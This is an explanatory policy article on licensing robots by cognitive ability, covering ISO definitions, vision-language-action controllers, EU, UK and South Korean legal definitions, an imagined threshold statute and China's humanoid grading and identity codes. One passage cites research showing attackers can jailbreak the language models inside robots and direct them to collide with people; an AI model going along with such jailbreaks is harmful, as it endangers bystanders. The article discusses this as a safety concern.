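# Licensing robots by cognitive ability: definition, measurement, older machines and enforcement

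## What is a robot licence based on cognitive ability?

A robot licence based on cognitive ability is an official permission that a maker, seller or owner would need for any robot whose measured ability to perceive, plan and act exceeds a level set in law. No country appears to have such a law in force, but parts of one exist. The European Parliament called in 2017 for a legal definition and a register of smart robots, China grades its humanoid robots by intelligence, and governments have long decided which cars and medical devices may be sold.

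### What a robot is, and what controls it

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO)'s *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021) defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that moves about, handles objects or positions them. "Actuated" means moved by motors or another source of power. Autonomy is the ability to carry out intended tasks based on what the machine senses, without human intervention. The definition covers both a factory welding arm and a humanoid, which a draft revision, ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), describes as a robot that has a body, head and limbs and looks and moves like a human. The definition excludes an arm that a person steers from a distance, which ISO calls a "robotic device".

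Humanoid robots are still rare, despite the attention they get. According to *Embodied AI*, a study by MERICS, a German think tank that focuses on China, Chinese firms made 12,800 humanoids in 2025, about 90 percent of the world's total, compared with some 556,000 industrial robots a year. Most robots in Chinese factories are fixed machines that do one job. MERICS also warns against judging humanoids by videos of them dancing and kickboxing, because engineers have usually programmed the moves beforehand or are steering the robots by remote control.

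A single-purpose robot repeats a program. In ISO's draft revision, the control program that sets a robot's capabilities is something that usually exists before installation and that only the manufacturer can modify afterwards. A vision-language-action model fits that picture badly. Its developers start from a vision-language model, a neural network that has learned from images and text on the web to describe pictures and answer questions about them. They then train it further on recordings of robots at work, until it puts out motor commands. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, trace the term to RT-2, a Google model of 2023, and write such a controller as a conditional probability:

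$$\pi(A_t \mid o_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is the input at time $t$, which consists of camera images, an instruction in ordinary language, and the state of the robot's joints. $A_t$ is a short sequence of upcoming movements. The model computes the movements from the input, the robot carries them out, and the cycle repeats. No one has programmed the robot for the particular kitchen or cup in front of it. One such model, π0.5, cleaned homes that were not in its training data.

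Much of the computing happens outside the robot's body. Kadam and Parsa found that wherever developers named their hardware, the main model ran on a desktop or data-centre processor or in the cloud. Small computers of the kind built into robots appeared only as one half of a split system. Google's Gemini Robotics, for example, keeps its large network in the cloud, where it responds in under 160 milliseconds, and a smaller decoder on the robot turns the result into motion. A navigation system called AsyncVLA tolerates delays of up to six seconds between the robot and the remote workstation that runs its large model. These are research set-ups, and commercial makers may run more of the computing on the robot itself. Still, if an inspector takes only the body away for testing, the test may miss most of the robot's ability.

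The same robot body can also be capable or nearly useless depending on what controls it. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry in a contest in which a simulated two-armed robot on wheels does household chores. The score is the share of each chore's goals that the robot meets. On 14 of the chores, the team handed control to an agent built on GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model. The agent averaged 0.639, while the team's own vision-language-action model averaged 0.108. The team picked those 14 because the agent had done better on them in trials, so the gap exaggerates the overall difference between the two. The 50 chores that the contest had already used in 2025 give a cleaner comparison. On those, the team's model improved from 0.260 to 0.371 with no change to the robot, mostly through longer and better training.

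A lawmaker who wants to license robots by ability has to use "robot" to mean the body together with its software. ISO's definition is useful because a note to it counts the control system, both hardware and software, as part of the robot. The definition doesn't specify whether that control system includes a rented server in another country.

### Registration, certification and licences

Registration means entering a model or a single machine in an official record, without judging its quality. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, generally requires firms that make or distribute devices for the American market to register every year. It warns buyers that an entry in its database "does not denote approval", but sellers still put "FDA Registered" on their websites.

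Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a product meets stated requirements. The procedure that leads to this statement is called conformity assessment. Gaia-X's *Certification*, a glossary entry that refers to the international standard ISO/IEC 17000, defines certification as "third-party attestation", so a maker that vouches for its own product has only issued a declaration. The statement alone gives the buyer no contractual or legal guarantee, according to a note in Gaia-X's *Attestation*.

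A licence is permission to make, sell or operate something that the law otherwise forbids. A statute's title is a poor guide to whether it requires a licence. *Economics of Occupational Licensing*, an older text on the regulation of trades, gives the example of the Illinois Physical Therapy Registration Act, which let anyone practise physical therapy and reserved only the title of "registered physical therapist". A robot law on that pattern would let anyone sell a highly capable machine, as long as they did not use an official label.

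The economist Friedman (1962), in *Capitalism and Freedom*, argued that doctors need only certification, not licensing. If the worry is that patients cannot tell a good doctor from a bad one, he wrote, certification gives them the information, and they should be free to decide what to do with it. He also expected established practitioners to press for each step from registration to certification to licensure, because a licence lets them keep newcomers out. By the same reasoning, a large robot maker might welcome an expensive test that a small rival cannot afford.

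Friedman's point about information works best when the person taking the risk chose the robot. A robot on a pavement or in a care home can hurt someone who never chose it and never saw its certificate. This seems to be the better reason for making licences compulsory, and it applies to some robots far more than to others. His remark that an examination taken twenty or thirty years ago hardly assures a doctor's quality today is harder to answer, because a robot's software can change overnight.

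### Why a lawmaker might choose cognitive ability

The case for using cognitive ability as a licensing criterion is that the better a robot plans and improvises, the more situations it can get into that nobody examined beforehand. When a machine repeats one program, its maker can list the hazards. A factory arm, for example, sweeps a known space at a known speed, and a fence around that space keeps people out. The maker can't list the hazards this way for a robot that is told to "clear the table" and works out the steps itself.

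Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, describe several ways AI-controlled robots can cause accidents or be misused. A humanoid might set a full glass of milk on a tilted table. Robots in a swarm might get stuck against one another and run people over while trying to free themselves. Researchers have also shown that attackers can bypass the safety rules of the language models inside some robots, which is known as jailbreaking, and direct the robots to collide with people. Perlo and colleagues conclude that the existing rules for industrial robots do not suit highly autonomous machines that keep learning, and they recommend mandatory testing and certification.

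Stanford Law School's *Licensing Powerful and Complex AI*, a short post covering both software and physical systems, proposes something closer to a licence by ability. The more powerful and complex an AI application is, the greater the need for a licence to develop and operate it, and the authority can revoke the licence later. The post defines "power" as the computing resources that the application needs, which is not the same as what a robot can do in a room. It also treats an application's use, such as diagnosing cancer, as one benchmark of its power and complexity.

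### An imagined statute

An invented law makes the difficulties easier to see. Suppose a statute provides that testers score every robot from 0 to 100 on perception, planning, physical execution and interaction with people. The four scores count equally, and a robot with an average of 60 or more needs a licence:

$$C = \frac{S_{\text{perception}} + S_{\text{planning}} + S_{\text{execution}} + S_{\text{interaction}}}{4}, \qquad \text{licence required if } C \geq 60$$

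The number $C$ is a composite score, meaning one number that combines scores on several abilities. The formula takes one line, but a working scheme needs seven parts:

1. The thing regulated, which could be a body, a piece of software, or one particular pairing of the two.
2. A scale on which to place it.
3. A threshold on that scale.
4. A tester: the maker, a private laboratory or a public authority.
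5. Licence conditions, including who must hold the licence and what would cost them it.
6. A rule for machines that people bought before the law came in.
7. Enforcement, which means someone who looks for unlicensed robots and a penalty worth avoiding.

The imagined statute supplies the second and third parts, refers vaguely to the first, and omits the other four. Even the second is incomplete, because the statute gives a range from 0 to 100 but no test.

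### Ability and danger

The strongest objection to the whole idea is that ability is not danger. How badly a machine can hurt someone depends on its weight, force and speed, on where it works, and on who is standing nearby. None of these appears in the formula. Three robots with invented scores show what follows:

| Robot | Perception | Planning | Physical execution | Interaction | Average | Licence? |
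|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welding arm | 20 | 5 | 90 | 5 | 30 | No |
| Talking desktop companion | 75 | 80 | 15 | 90 | 65 | Yes |
| Warehouse humanoid | 70 | 60 | 55 | 55 | 60 | Yes |

A licence based on cognitive ability depends on a robot's cognitive abilities rather than on how much physical harm it can do. The maker of a companion robot that could hardly lift a cup needs a licence if the robot reaches the cognitive threshold, while a welding arm that can kill a person falls well below it.

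The evidence on injuries does not settle whether robots should be licensed by cognitive ability. Perlo and colleagues call accidental harm a longstanding issue in industrial robotics, so people were getting hurt well before robots could plan anything. They also cite reports of more industrial injuries after firms brought in AI-controlled robots. This increase would support an ability criterion only if the robots' ability caused it, and the pace of work or the number of machines may have gone up at the same time.

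If anything, the glass of milk example suggests that a more able robot would make fewer mistakes. The robot fails because it does not understand tilted tables, and a more able one would have put the glass somewhere else. More ability widens the range of things a robot can attempt and reduces mistakes within that range. Nobody seems to know which effect is larger, or whether the answer is the same in a warehouse as in a nursery.

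A defender of licensing by cognitive ability could make a narrower claim. Ordinary machine-safety rules already cover weight, force and speed, which is why the welding arm has a fence. The licence would add to those rules, with cognitive ability serving as a proxy for the risk of harm that a maker could not have listed in advance. This position is reasonable, but it makes it harder to explain why the desktop companion would need a licence. Its unforeseen harms would have to come through what it tells people, and a robot licence is an odd way to regulate that.

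### Trigger threshold and pass mark

A capability threshold is any level of measured ability at which a legal duty begins or a permission becomes available. These two functions are easily confused. The 60 in the imagined statute is a trigger threshold, because a robot that scores 60 or more needs a licence. A pass mark is the minimum ability that a robot must show before the authority grants a licence.

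Driving licences have a pass mark but no such trigger threshold. Everyone who wants to drive on a public road needs a licence, however well they drive, so a candidate gains nothing by driving badly in the test. Under the imagined statute, a low score is worth money because it exempts the robot from the scheme.

A robot that scores 64, 66, 60 and 58 on four abilities has a total of 248 and an average of 62. Its maker can escape the licence by bringing the total below 240, which could be done by removing nine points from a single ability. If lawmakers also set a pass mark of 75 on the same average, the maker would need a total of 300, or 52 more points, to earn the licence. Removing nine points is likely to be far cheaper than adding 52.

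Together, these rules would keep a robot with an average between 60 and 75 off the market, because it would need a licence but score too low to get one. A less able robot, averaging 59, could be sold with no check at all. Machines in the middle of the scale may attempt a lot and get much of it wrong, which could justify treating them more strictly, but it is hard to believe that this pattern starts at exactly 60.

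Lawmakers could base the pass mark on something narrower, such as whether the robot notices a person in its path and stops. This is probably the better design, but it does not fully separate the two incentives, because noticing people is part of perception, which counts towards the average. For example, better detection of people could add 12 points to a robot's perception score and raise its average from 58 to 61. The robot would then need a licence because its maker had made it safer to stand next to.

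## How have laws defined an intelligent robot?

The European Parliament, the UK government and South Korea's legislature have each defined an intelligent robot, or something close to one. The Parliament wanted to settle who pays when a robot causes harm, the UK government wanted to screen company takeovers, and South Korea wanted to build up its robot industry. None of them was trying to license robots by ability, so each definition suits its original purpose better than it would suit licensing.

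Legal definitions of an intelligent robot are easier to compare when applied to three example machines. A robot vacuum cleaner maps a flat and steers around the furniture. A factory arm, bolted to the floor, repeats a welding program and has no camera. A home humanoid tidies up under the control of a vision-language-action model. Most people would probably call only the humanoid intelligent, but the machines are often classified differently under the legal definitions.

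### The European Parliament's "smart robot"

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) is a resolution of 16 February 2017. In it, members asked the European Commission, the body that drafts EU laws, to propose rules on liability for robots. According to the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*, the official summary, 451 members voted in favour and 138 against, with 20 abstentions. The vote created no legal duties for robot makers or owners. Members wanted the Commission to define "smart autonomous robots" and to take these characteristics into consideration:

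- The robot gains autonomy through sensors or by exchanging data with its environment, and it trades and analyses those data.
- It learns from experience and interaction (an optional criterion).
- It has at least a minor physical support.
- It adapts its behaviour and actions to its environment.
- It is not alive in the biological sense.

An official could easily check for a body and for biological life. Requiring a body excludes chatbots, and the clause about life excludes animals such as guide dogs. Adaptation is harder to check because members did not specify how much a machine needs. The vacuum cleaner adapts when it turns away from a chair leg, but so does a lift door that reopens when someone steps in.

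An annex to the same resolution contains a shorter list, which includes learning without calling it "optional". An optional criterion can't exclude any machine, but if learning is compulsory, an official has to decide when it must happen. Developers train a humanoid's model before they sell it, and the robot may learn nothing further in its owner's home. A robot vacuum cleaner may improve its map of the flat every week, so the annex, read literally, fits it better than the humanoid.

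Members also proposed an EU-wide register of advanced robots, "where relevant and necessary for specific categories of robots", and left the Commission to decide which robots belonged in it. The main purpose was traceability. One option would have linked the register to a compensation fund for accidents. Anyone who dealt with a robot could use its registration number to look up who had paid into the fund and the limits of the fund's liability. A new EU agency for robotics and AI might run the register and give governments technical advice.

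This would have been registration, not certification or licensing. The annex does contain a "licence" for designers and another for users, but these are codes of conduct. Under them, for example, designers should build in kill switches, and users may not turn a robot into a weapon. No authority grants these licences or can take them away.

According to The Robot Report, the robot makers' trade association, EUnited Robotics, opposed the plan, arguing that compulsory insurance, a fund and "a complicated system of registration" would burden small firms with huge costs and bureaucracy. The Commission replied in May 2017 that it would study the criteria further, decide whether it needed legal definitions, and set up an advisory body instead of an agency, according to a lawyers' summary in the National Law Review.

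*Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* (Mahler, 2024) describes how the Commission responded to Parliament piece by piece, through the AI Act and a new Machinery Regulation that does not use the word "robot". Seven years after the vote, the term "smart robot" had still not entered legislation. The EU does not seem to have created a register of robots.

### The UK's "advanced robotics"

British drafters came closer to making cognition a legal criterion. Their definition is in Schedule 2, *Advanced robotics*, of 2021 regulations under the National Security and Investment Act, which lets ministers screen takeovers that might threaten national security. Investors must notify the government and wait for approval before they acquire more than a quarter of the shares or votes in a company that develops or produces advanced robotics in the UK. A deal that goes ahead without approval is legally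 void. The same duty applies if the company only makes core components specially designed for such robots. The rules don't require permission to make, sell or own the robot itself.

To count as advanced robotics, a machine must be capable of "multifunctional physical actions", such as positioning parts, tools or itself in three-dimensional space. It must also be autonomous, able to collect large amounts of high-quality data about its surroundings, or both.

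The drafters treated cognition as part of autonomy. They listed nine abilities that can make a machine "cognitive": perceiving, reasoning, learning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, making decisions, communicating or organising. Because the list ends in "or", a machine that perceives but cannot reason seems to qualify, and they did not specify how well it must perceive.

A machine might even qualify without any of the nine abilities. In the schedule, the basic meaning of autonomy is the ability to act independently of human control. Its characteristics "may include" learning from repeated tasks and combining physical, sensory and cognitive capabilities to choose a course of action that varies with the surroundings. "May include" normally introduces examples, so autonomy here does not strictly require cognition.

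The amount of cognition matters only where the drafters excluded industrial systems that perform repetitive functions "with very basic or no sensors or cognitive ability". This is about the closest any of these laws comes to a cognitive threshold, and the only measure it gives is "very basic". Two examples of what is excluded clarify this a little: simple sensors that don't let a machine change its behaviour without human help, and devices that need a pre-set sequence of actions.

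The definition also excludes machines that are "readily available for purchase by consumers", such as vacuum cleaning robots, but it covers self-driving vehicles even if consumers can buy them. A home humanoid can therefore count as advanced robotics while it is a prototype and stop counting once shops sell it, even if its abilities stay the same.

That makes sense in a takeover law, since a foreign investor presumably has less to gain from technology that anyone can buy and take apart. It would be backwards in a safety law, because the robot would no longer meet the definition just as it began to enter people's homes.

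### South Korea's "intelligent robot"

South Korea's *Intelligent Robots Development and Distribution Promotion Act* (2008) has a much shorter definition. In the text as amended to 2016, an intelligent robot is a mechanical device that "perceives the external environment for itself, discerns circumstances, and moves voluntarily". Legislators later added the software that operates the device to the definition. The Act mainly promotes the robot industry. It provides for five-year plans, funding, industrial statistics and "robotlands", which are areas set aside for robot facilities. A company whose product meets the definition can therefore expect support more than obligations.

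The short definition is no easier to apply. A 2022 law journal article, *법률용어로서의 “로봇(Robot)” 개념에 관한 일고찰* (roughly, "A review of 'robot' as a legal term"), concludes that the definition has little effect in the legal system, is hard to understand, and could needlessly exclude robots that deserve support. The article recommends deleting "intelligent", starting from a more technical concept of a robot, and listing examples.

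Legislators added real obligations to the Act in 2023, but these apply to outdoor mobile robots. The amendment let the responsible minister certify the robots' safety against a checklist and made insurance compulsory, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Bill amending Intelligent Robot Development and Promotion Act (Bill no. 2116941)*. The Act's current table of contents, published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (KLRI, 2025), also lists an article on revoking a certificate.

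A delivery or patrol robot needs the certificate to use the pavement, where the law then treats it as a pedestrian. The scheme covers robots that weigh up to 500 kilograms and travel at no more than 15 kilometres an hour, according to K-스마트시티's *자율주행 실외 로봇 배송* (2023), a government guide to delivery robots. If a robot jaywalks or travels on the road, its operator pays a fine of 30,000 won, which The Korea Times (2023) converted to $23.

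Testers check 16 items, including speed control, emergency stopping, obstacle detection and crossing the road, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Newbility Expands Nationwide with Safety-Certified Autonomous Robots*, which covered one of the first robots to pass. The permission can be narrower if the maker skips a test. Hyundai obtained a certificate in June 2026 for MobED Pro, a wheeled transport robot that weighs up to 132.5 kilograms, according to Shin (2026) in *HyundaiMotor’s Robot Hits the Streets*. Hyundai applied without the crossing test, so the robot may not use pedestrian crossings. Its remote control also works only over short-range radio, which keeps the robot within the operator's sight.

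Although it is called a certification, this scheme works as a licence in the sense used here, because a robot may not use the pavement without it. The scheme depends very little on the meaning of "intelligent". A robot needs the certificate because of where it will operate, and the tests cover what it will do there. Leaving out the crossing test only reduced the area where Hyundai's robot could work. Under the imagined statute, by contrast, a maker could avoid the licence altogether by keeping its robot's score below 60.

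Korea's workplace safety rules are hard to apply to humanoids for a different reason. They normally require a fence around an industrial robot, with exceptions for robots that meet recognised safety standards. A law-firm adviser explains in ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 로봇이 산업현장서 사고친다면?*, an article on workplace accidents involving humanoids, that a two-legged humanoid fits neither the definition of a fixed industrial robot nor the idea of a robot cell.

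The industry ministry has since approved a special exemption for trials. One company will place 20 mobile humanoids at semiconductor, car, shipbuilding and logistics sites, according to 이 (2026) in *규제 문턱 낮추고 예산 늘리고"…로봇 中企, 제도 수혜 본격화*, a report on support for small robot firms. A humanoid that probably meets the definition of an intelligent robot in one Korean law can thus have no clear place in another. 곽 (2026) reported in *미중 피지컬AI 분초마다 진화하는데… 한국 ‘로봇법’은 3년째 제자리* that by October 2026 members of parliament had proposed five amendments to the robot Act, all stuck in committee.

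### Autonomy is not ability

All three definitions rely on some idea of autonomy. The best-known scale of autonomy comes from SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers. Its standard J3016 sorts driving automation into six levels, according to who does which part of the driving:

| Level | Who steers and controls speed? | Who watches the road? | Who takes over if something goes wrong? |
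|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Person | Person | Person |
| 1 | Person and system: the system does one of the two | Person | Person |
| 2 | System | Person | Person |
| 3 | System | System | Person, when the system requests it |
| 4 | System | System | System |
| 5 | System | System | System |

Levels 4 and 5 look the same in the table because they differ only in where and when the system can drive itself. A Level 4 system does so only under the conditions its maker designed it for, such as one district in good weather, while a Level 5 system can drive anywhere and in any conditions that a human driver could manage.

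The levels don't measure how well the system drives. A slow shuttle that circles a closed campus with nobody on board could be Level 4. A car that steers skilfully through heavy city traffic is Level 2 if its driver has to keep watching the road, even though it handles much harder situations than the shuttle. Engineers could halve the car's error rate without moving it up a level. A law about the quality of driving needs a separate standard for it, like the one in Britain's test for self-driving cars.

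Mahler suggests that graded autonomy could apply to robots generally. Such grades describe reasonably well who is in charge of a robot. A robot vacuum cleaner runs unsupervised while its owner is out, whereas a humanoid may have a remote worker who watches through its cameras and takes over when it gets stuck. On a scale like SAE's, the vacuum cleaner would rank above the humanoid, although the humanoid can do far more. A law that required licences above a certain level of autonomy would therefore cover the vacuum cleaner before the humanoid.

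Autonomy can also change while ability stays the same. If the remote worker logs off, the humanoid has the same model and hands as before, but nobody is there to catch its mistakes. That is a good reason to care about autonomy, but not to use it as a measure of cognitive ability. With nobody watching, a clumsy robot might well be more dangerous than a skilled one.

The European Parliament combined independence and sophistication in its description of robot autonomy. It described autonomy as the "ability to take decisions and implement them in the outside world" without external control, but added that the degree of autonomy depends on how sophisticated the robot's interaction with its environment is designed to be. An unsupervised vacuum cleaner is highly autonomous by the first part of this description but barely autonomous by the second.

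### Which machines the definitions catch

If the Parliament's lists are treated as requirements, the definitions classify the three machines roughly as follows. "Probably" marks an interpretation that a court could reject.

| Definition | Robot vacuum cleaner | Factory arm | Home humanoid | What an official would have to guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament, main list | Probably | No | Yes | How much adaptation is enough |
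| European Parliament, annex | Yes, if updating a map is learning | No | Yes, if training before sale is learning | What learning is, and when it must happen |
| UK "advanced robotics" | No, named as an exclusion | Probably not, as repetitive automation | Yes, until consumers can readily buy it | What "very basic" and "readily available" mean |
| South Korean "intelligent robot" | Probably | No | Yes, when nobody is steering it | What it takes to "discern circumstances" |

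The factory arm seems easy to classify only because it has no camera. If its owner added one, along with software that finds parts lying at odd angles in a bin and chooses how to grip them, the arm would perceive its surroundings and adapt to them. It could then plausibly meet every definition in the table except perhaps the annex's, which also mentions learning.

A simpler camera that only stops the arm when no part arrives is harder to classify. Stopping is a change of behaviour, so the camera doesn't quite match the UK's example of a sensor that gives a machine no ability to react. But the arm's cognitive ability might still be "very basic", so two careful officials could classify it differently.

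A remote operator is the main difficulty in classifying the humanoid. Under the British definition, a machine can have autonomy even if manual control, including remote control, complements what it does independently. The Korean definition has no such clause, so an official would have to decide whether a robot "moves voluntarily" if it works alone for most of the day but a person steers it up the stairs.

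Both countries' definitions are hard to apply to software on a remote server. South Korea's includes the software required to operate the device, which seems to cover a model in the cloud as well as one inside the robot. The UK's counts hardware or software for "sophisticated computational capabilities" as a core component, but it doesn't cover a company that makes only core components unless the company has specially designed or modified them for advanced robotics. GPT-6 Astra, which controlled a simulated household robot in the contest described earlier, is a general-purpose model, so that clause would presumably not cover its developer, even though the model could supply most of a robot's ability.

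### What words can settle

A definition works well when an official can apply it from documents or a quick inspection. Lawmakers can specify whether a machine needs a body, whether remote software counts as part of it, and whether help from a human operator exempts it. They can also limit the law to certain places, as South Korea did with pavements. Some cases will still be unclear, but further drafting can resolve many of them.

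Drafting does not help in the same way with "adapts", "discerns" or "very basic", because these are matters of degree. The UK's list of nine cognitive abilities is fairly thorough, but even with a longer list, an official would not know how much planning or perception is enough. To decide that, someone has to give the robot a task, watch what it does, and compare the result with a fixed standard.

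Listing products by name, as the Korean journal article recommends, avoids some of this guesswork and is quick and predictable for machines that already exist. It works less well when a product changes. The UK exclusion names vacuum cleaning robots, so a maker could argue that it still applied to its robot after adding an arm and a much better model.

A test can't replace the definition either. Lawmakers first have to decide which machines must take the test, or every lift door and dishwasher would need a score. The imagined statute could cover any motor-driven machine that uses sensor data to choose among different movements, and count its software as part of the machine wherever that software runs. This definition would cover the vacuum cleaner and the humanoid but not the welding arm without a camera. It would also cover the lift door, so lawmakers would need a few named exclusions and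 a way to review them. Testers would then determine whether the vacuum cleaner scores 15 or 65.

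## How does China grade and register humanoid robots?

China grades humanoid robots on a scale from L0 to L5 and registers individual machines under a 29-character identity code. The industry ministry issued the scale in November 2026, and it is probably the closest thing anywhere to an official measure of robot intelligence. No legal duty in China appears to depend on a robot's grade, so the scale does not work as a licensing threshold.

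The scale and the code apply only to humanoids. A draft guideline from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) describes them as AI-driven machines with a human-like form that can perform complex tasks autonomously, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). By that description, a robot vacuum cleaner or a factory arm gets no grade, however good its software is. A humanoid's software might also go ungraded if its maker put it into a box with one arm.

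### The first scale

The Chinese Institute of Electronics, a professional association, published the first scale in May 2025 under the number T/CIE 298-2025. The Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, which develops humanoids itself, led the drafting. The scale has five levels, L1 to L5, and covers four dimensions of ability, according to China Daily's *First humanoid robot intelligence grading standard released* (2025):

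- Perception and cognition: the robot takes in information about its surroundings and its own state, understands it, and reasons from it.
- Decision-making and learning: the robot plans tasks and makes decisions in changing conditions, with methods such as large AI models or learning from demonstrations.
- Execution and performance: the robot controls its joints and hands, keeps its balance, finds its way and carries out complex actions.
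- Collaboration and interaction: the robot communicates and works safely with people and other robots.

The dimensions overlap. Reasoning and "precise perception" each appear under both perception and decision-making, so a robot with poor vision might lose marks twice. Execution includes balance and joint control, which few people would call intelligence, so a robot that walks well but plans badly presumably gets some credit for walking. The imagined statute divides ability in much the same way and has the same problems.

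The four dimensions contain 22 primary indicators. The drafters also included a general safety baseline and linked the scale to typical uses.

Makers can use the scale to design products, compare their performance and declare what their robots can do. A maker's announcement that its own robot is L3 is a declaration, not a certificate. Other standards bodies have started to build on the scale. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Association's *人形机器人数据集应用 第 1 部分* (2025), a draft standard for grading the data that trains household humanoids, lists T/CIE 298-2025 among the documents users need to apply the draft.

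### The ministry's scale

MIIT approved an industry-wide scale, SJ/T 12355—2026, in its Announcement No. 30 on 16 November 2026. The scale's title translates roughly as "Humanoid robots: grading of intelligence capability". According to CNFOL's *工信部发布5项人形机器人标准* (2026), it runs from L0 to L5 and took effect on the day of publication. The same announcement contained four other standards, on joints, robot hands, training sites and training data.

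The ministry's scale has the same four dimensions as the association's but adds a level at the bottom. The overlap is not surprising because, according to Xinhua's *China's first national standard system for humanoid robotics*, the secretary-general of MIIT's committee for humanoid standards is also deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Institute of Electronics.

Public accounts of the ministry's scale name the dimensions and levels but don't explain what a robot must do to reach each level or how four results are combined into one grade. If a robot reaches L4 in execution but only L2 in decision-making, its overall grade could be L2, L3 or L4, depending on the rule for combining them.

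No account names an official tester either. CNFOL reported that the committee plans to connect the new standards with testing and certification next, which suggests that there was no settled way to get an official grade when the scale took effect.

It is also unclear whether a grade applies to the whole robot or only to its performance at a particular task. CFi.CN's *人形机器人标准落地 评测与数据双主线受益* (2026), an item on an investor news feed, reports brokers' claims that grading focuses on how well a specialised model performs a specific task. If they are right, a robot could be L3 at sorting parcels and L1 in a kitchen, and a licensing law would have to name the task as well as the level. But the brokers were explaining which shares might benefit, and the official aims, such as a "common language" for comparing products, are consistent with either kind of grade.

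The missing descriptions might resemble those in a scheme from the chip designer Arm, which defines six levels by how a robot behaves, according to Spider's Web's *Roboty dostały skalę od 0 do 5* (2026). At RL0, a robot follows fixed rules, so even an extremely fast and precise factory arm can rank at the bottom. An RL1 robot plans within a set task, and an RL2 robot adjusts when it meets an obstacle or loses its grip. At RL3, the robot takes account of the wider situation and the purpose of the task, and at RL5 it improves its own strategies with experience.

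An inspector could check for RL2 by putting a box in the robot's way. RL3 would be harder to check, because "takes account of the wider situation" is nearly as vague as "discerns circumstances" in the Korean definition. Arm calls its scheme a starting point, not an official standard. Among Chinese robot makers, Unitree joined the wider initiative, and Fourier and Galbot helped with the classification.

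China already grades other AI devices under a national standard. In July 2026, three testing bodies published the first results. They rated 66 devices L3, the highest level available at the time, according to ChinaAET's *共66款！我国首批L3级AI终端测试结果公布* (2026). There seems to be no comparable public list of graded humanoids.

Home appliances have another scale, from L1 to L5, in which each level includes the functions of the one below. Yesky's *智能家电新国标实施* (2026), a consumer technology article, gives remote switching as an example of L1, and companion and housework robots as examples of L5. A home humanoid might therefore be an L5 appliance and an L2 humanoid, so a level means little unless the seller also names the standard. Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that another document, on grading "embodied intelligence" (AI that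 acts through a physical body), has reached the approval stage.

### Minimum figures in the national standards

China's market regulator announced six national standards for humanoids in October 2026 that take effect on 1 April 2027. Five set technical requirements: general rules, perception, decision-making and planning, motion control, and task operation. The sixth covers simulation platforms for testing, according to China Central Television's *首批人形机器人领域国家标准发布* (2026).

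These standards contain minimum figures instead of a ladder of grades. E Lei, whose centre led the drafting of the motion-control standard, explained some of them in Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026):

| What the robot does | Figure |
|---|---|
| Grasps rigid objects with one arm | At least 90% success |
| Grasps soft or fragile objects with one arm | At least 85% success |
| Extracts and combines information | At least 95% accuracy |
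| Moves heavy objects to a set place | 15 kg or more (suggested) |
| Walks on flat ground with no load | Top stable speed of at least 1 metre per second |
| Walks near people | At most 0.5 metres per second (suggested) |
| Updates information about its own body | At least 200 times per second |
| Calculates whole-body movement | Within 20 milliseconds |
| Controls each joint | Every millisecond or faster (suggested) |

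E called the figures a "floor", not a "ceiling". They work like pass marks, although a robot that misses them loses no legal permission. Most of them measure strength, speed and control. The 95 percent figure comes closest to measuring cognition, but it covers only whether the robot takes in information correctly, not whether it makes a sensible plan.

The floor is fairly low for real work. A robot that succeeds in 90 percent of its grasps fails once in ten. If it has to pick up ten rigid objects in a row, and each attempt is independent of the others, its chance of doing so without a failure is

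$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

Factories may need much better performance than the national minimum. *人形机器人与具身智能实景实训工作计划表*, a planning template on the Beijing government's website, gives the example of a robot that plugs high-voltage test connectors into batteries. The robot should recognise parts with at least 98 percent accuracy, finish each operation within 15 seconds and succeed at least 99 percent of the time. At 240 operations an hour, a robot with a 99 percent success rate would fail two or three times an hour, and one with a 90 percent rate would fail 24 times. A buyer learns more from a robot's success rate on the actual job than from the national minimum.

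The standard for simulation platforms should at least make results easier to compare, because testers can put different robots through the same virtual scenes under the same rules. MIIT has also approved a test method for embodied AI, YD/T 6770—2026, which took effect on 1 June 2026. For both simulated and real-world tests, it covers how to set up the environment, choose tasks, run the test and calculate the results, according to Economic Information Daily's *加速产业规模化 具身智能标准持续完善* (2026). The reports do not connect this method with the L0 to L5 grades. Work on a separate series of national test methods for humanoids had only just started in August 2026, Securities Times reported.

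The firms whose robots will face these standards helped write them. Unitree, UBTECH and Xiaomi Robotics worked on the perception standard, according to Gasgoo. The founder of Unitree and a co-founder of its rival AgiBot are deputy directors of MIIT's standards committee, according to Xinhua. E told Beijing Daily that the figures came from repeated discussions with leading firms, start-ups and users. Such involvement is normal for industrial standards, and it brings in people who know what robots can do. In a licensing law, it would let makers help set the level at which their own products need permission.

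### The 29-character identity code

MIIT's standards committee launched a register for humanoids in May 2026, together with a standard for managing each robot from production to recycling. Every robot gets its own code, which must stay the same for the robot's life. The code has 2 characters for the country, 4 for the company, 6 for the model and 17 for the serial number, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026).

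These fields fill all 29 characters, leaving no room for an intelligence grade or a software version. The register could store such details separately, but the published descriptions do not mention a grade.

The main purpose is to trace responsibility. The committee's director, Xie Shaofeng, pointed out that after an accident it is hard to tell whether the user made a mistake or the product had a defect unless someone has kept reliable data. Xinhua's *人形机器人拥有“身份证” 行业探索全生命周期管理* (2026) describes duties at several stages of a robot's life:

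- Makers must control quality throughout production.
- Someone must enter every humanoid sold or used in China in the product information system.
- When a service company replaces a key part, it must first get authorisation, then link the code to the repaired robot again and retest it.
- Before recycling, someone must erase the robot's stored data and remove all its links to accounts or other systems.

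Makers must also recall robots if they find a common defect, and nobody may refurbish and resell scrapped robots, according to Xinhua's *China rolls out "digital ID" system to regulate booming humanoid robot sector* (2026).

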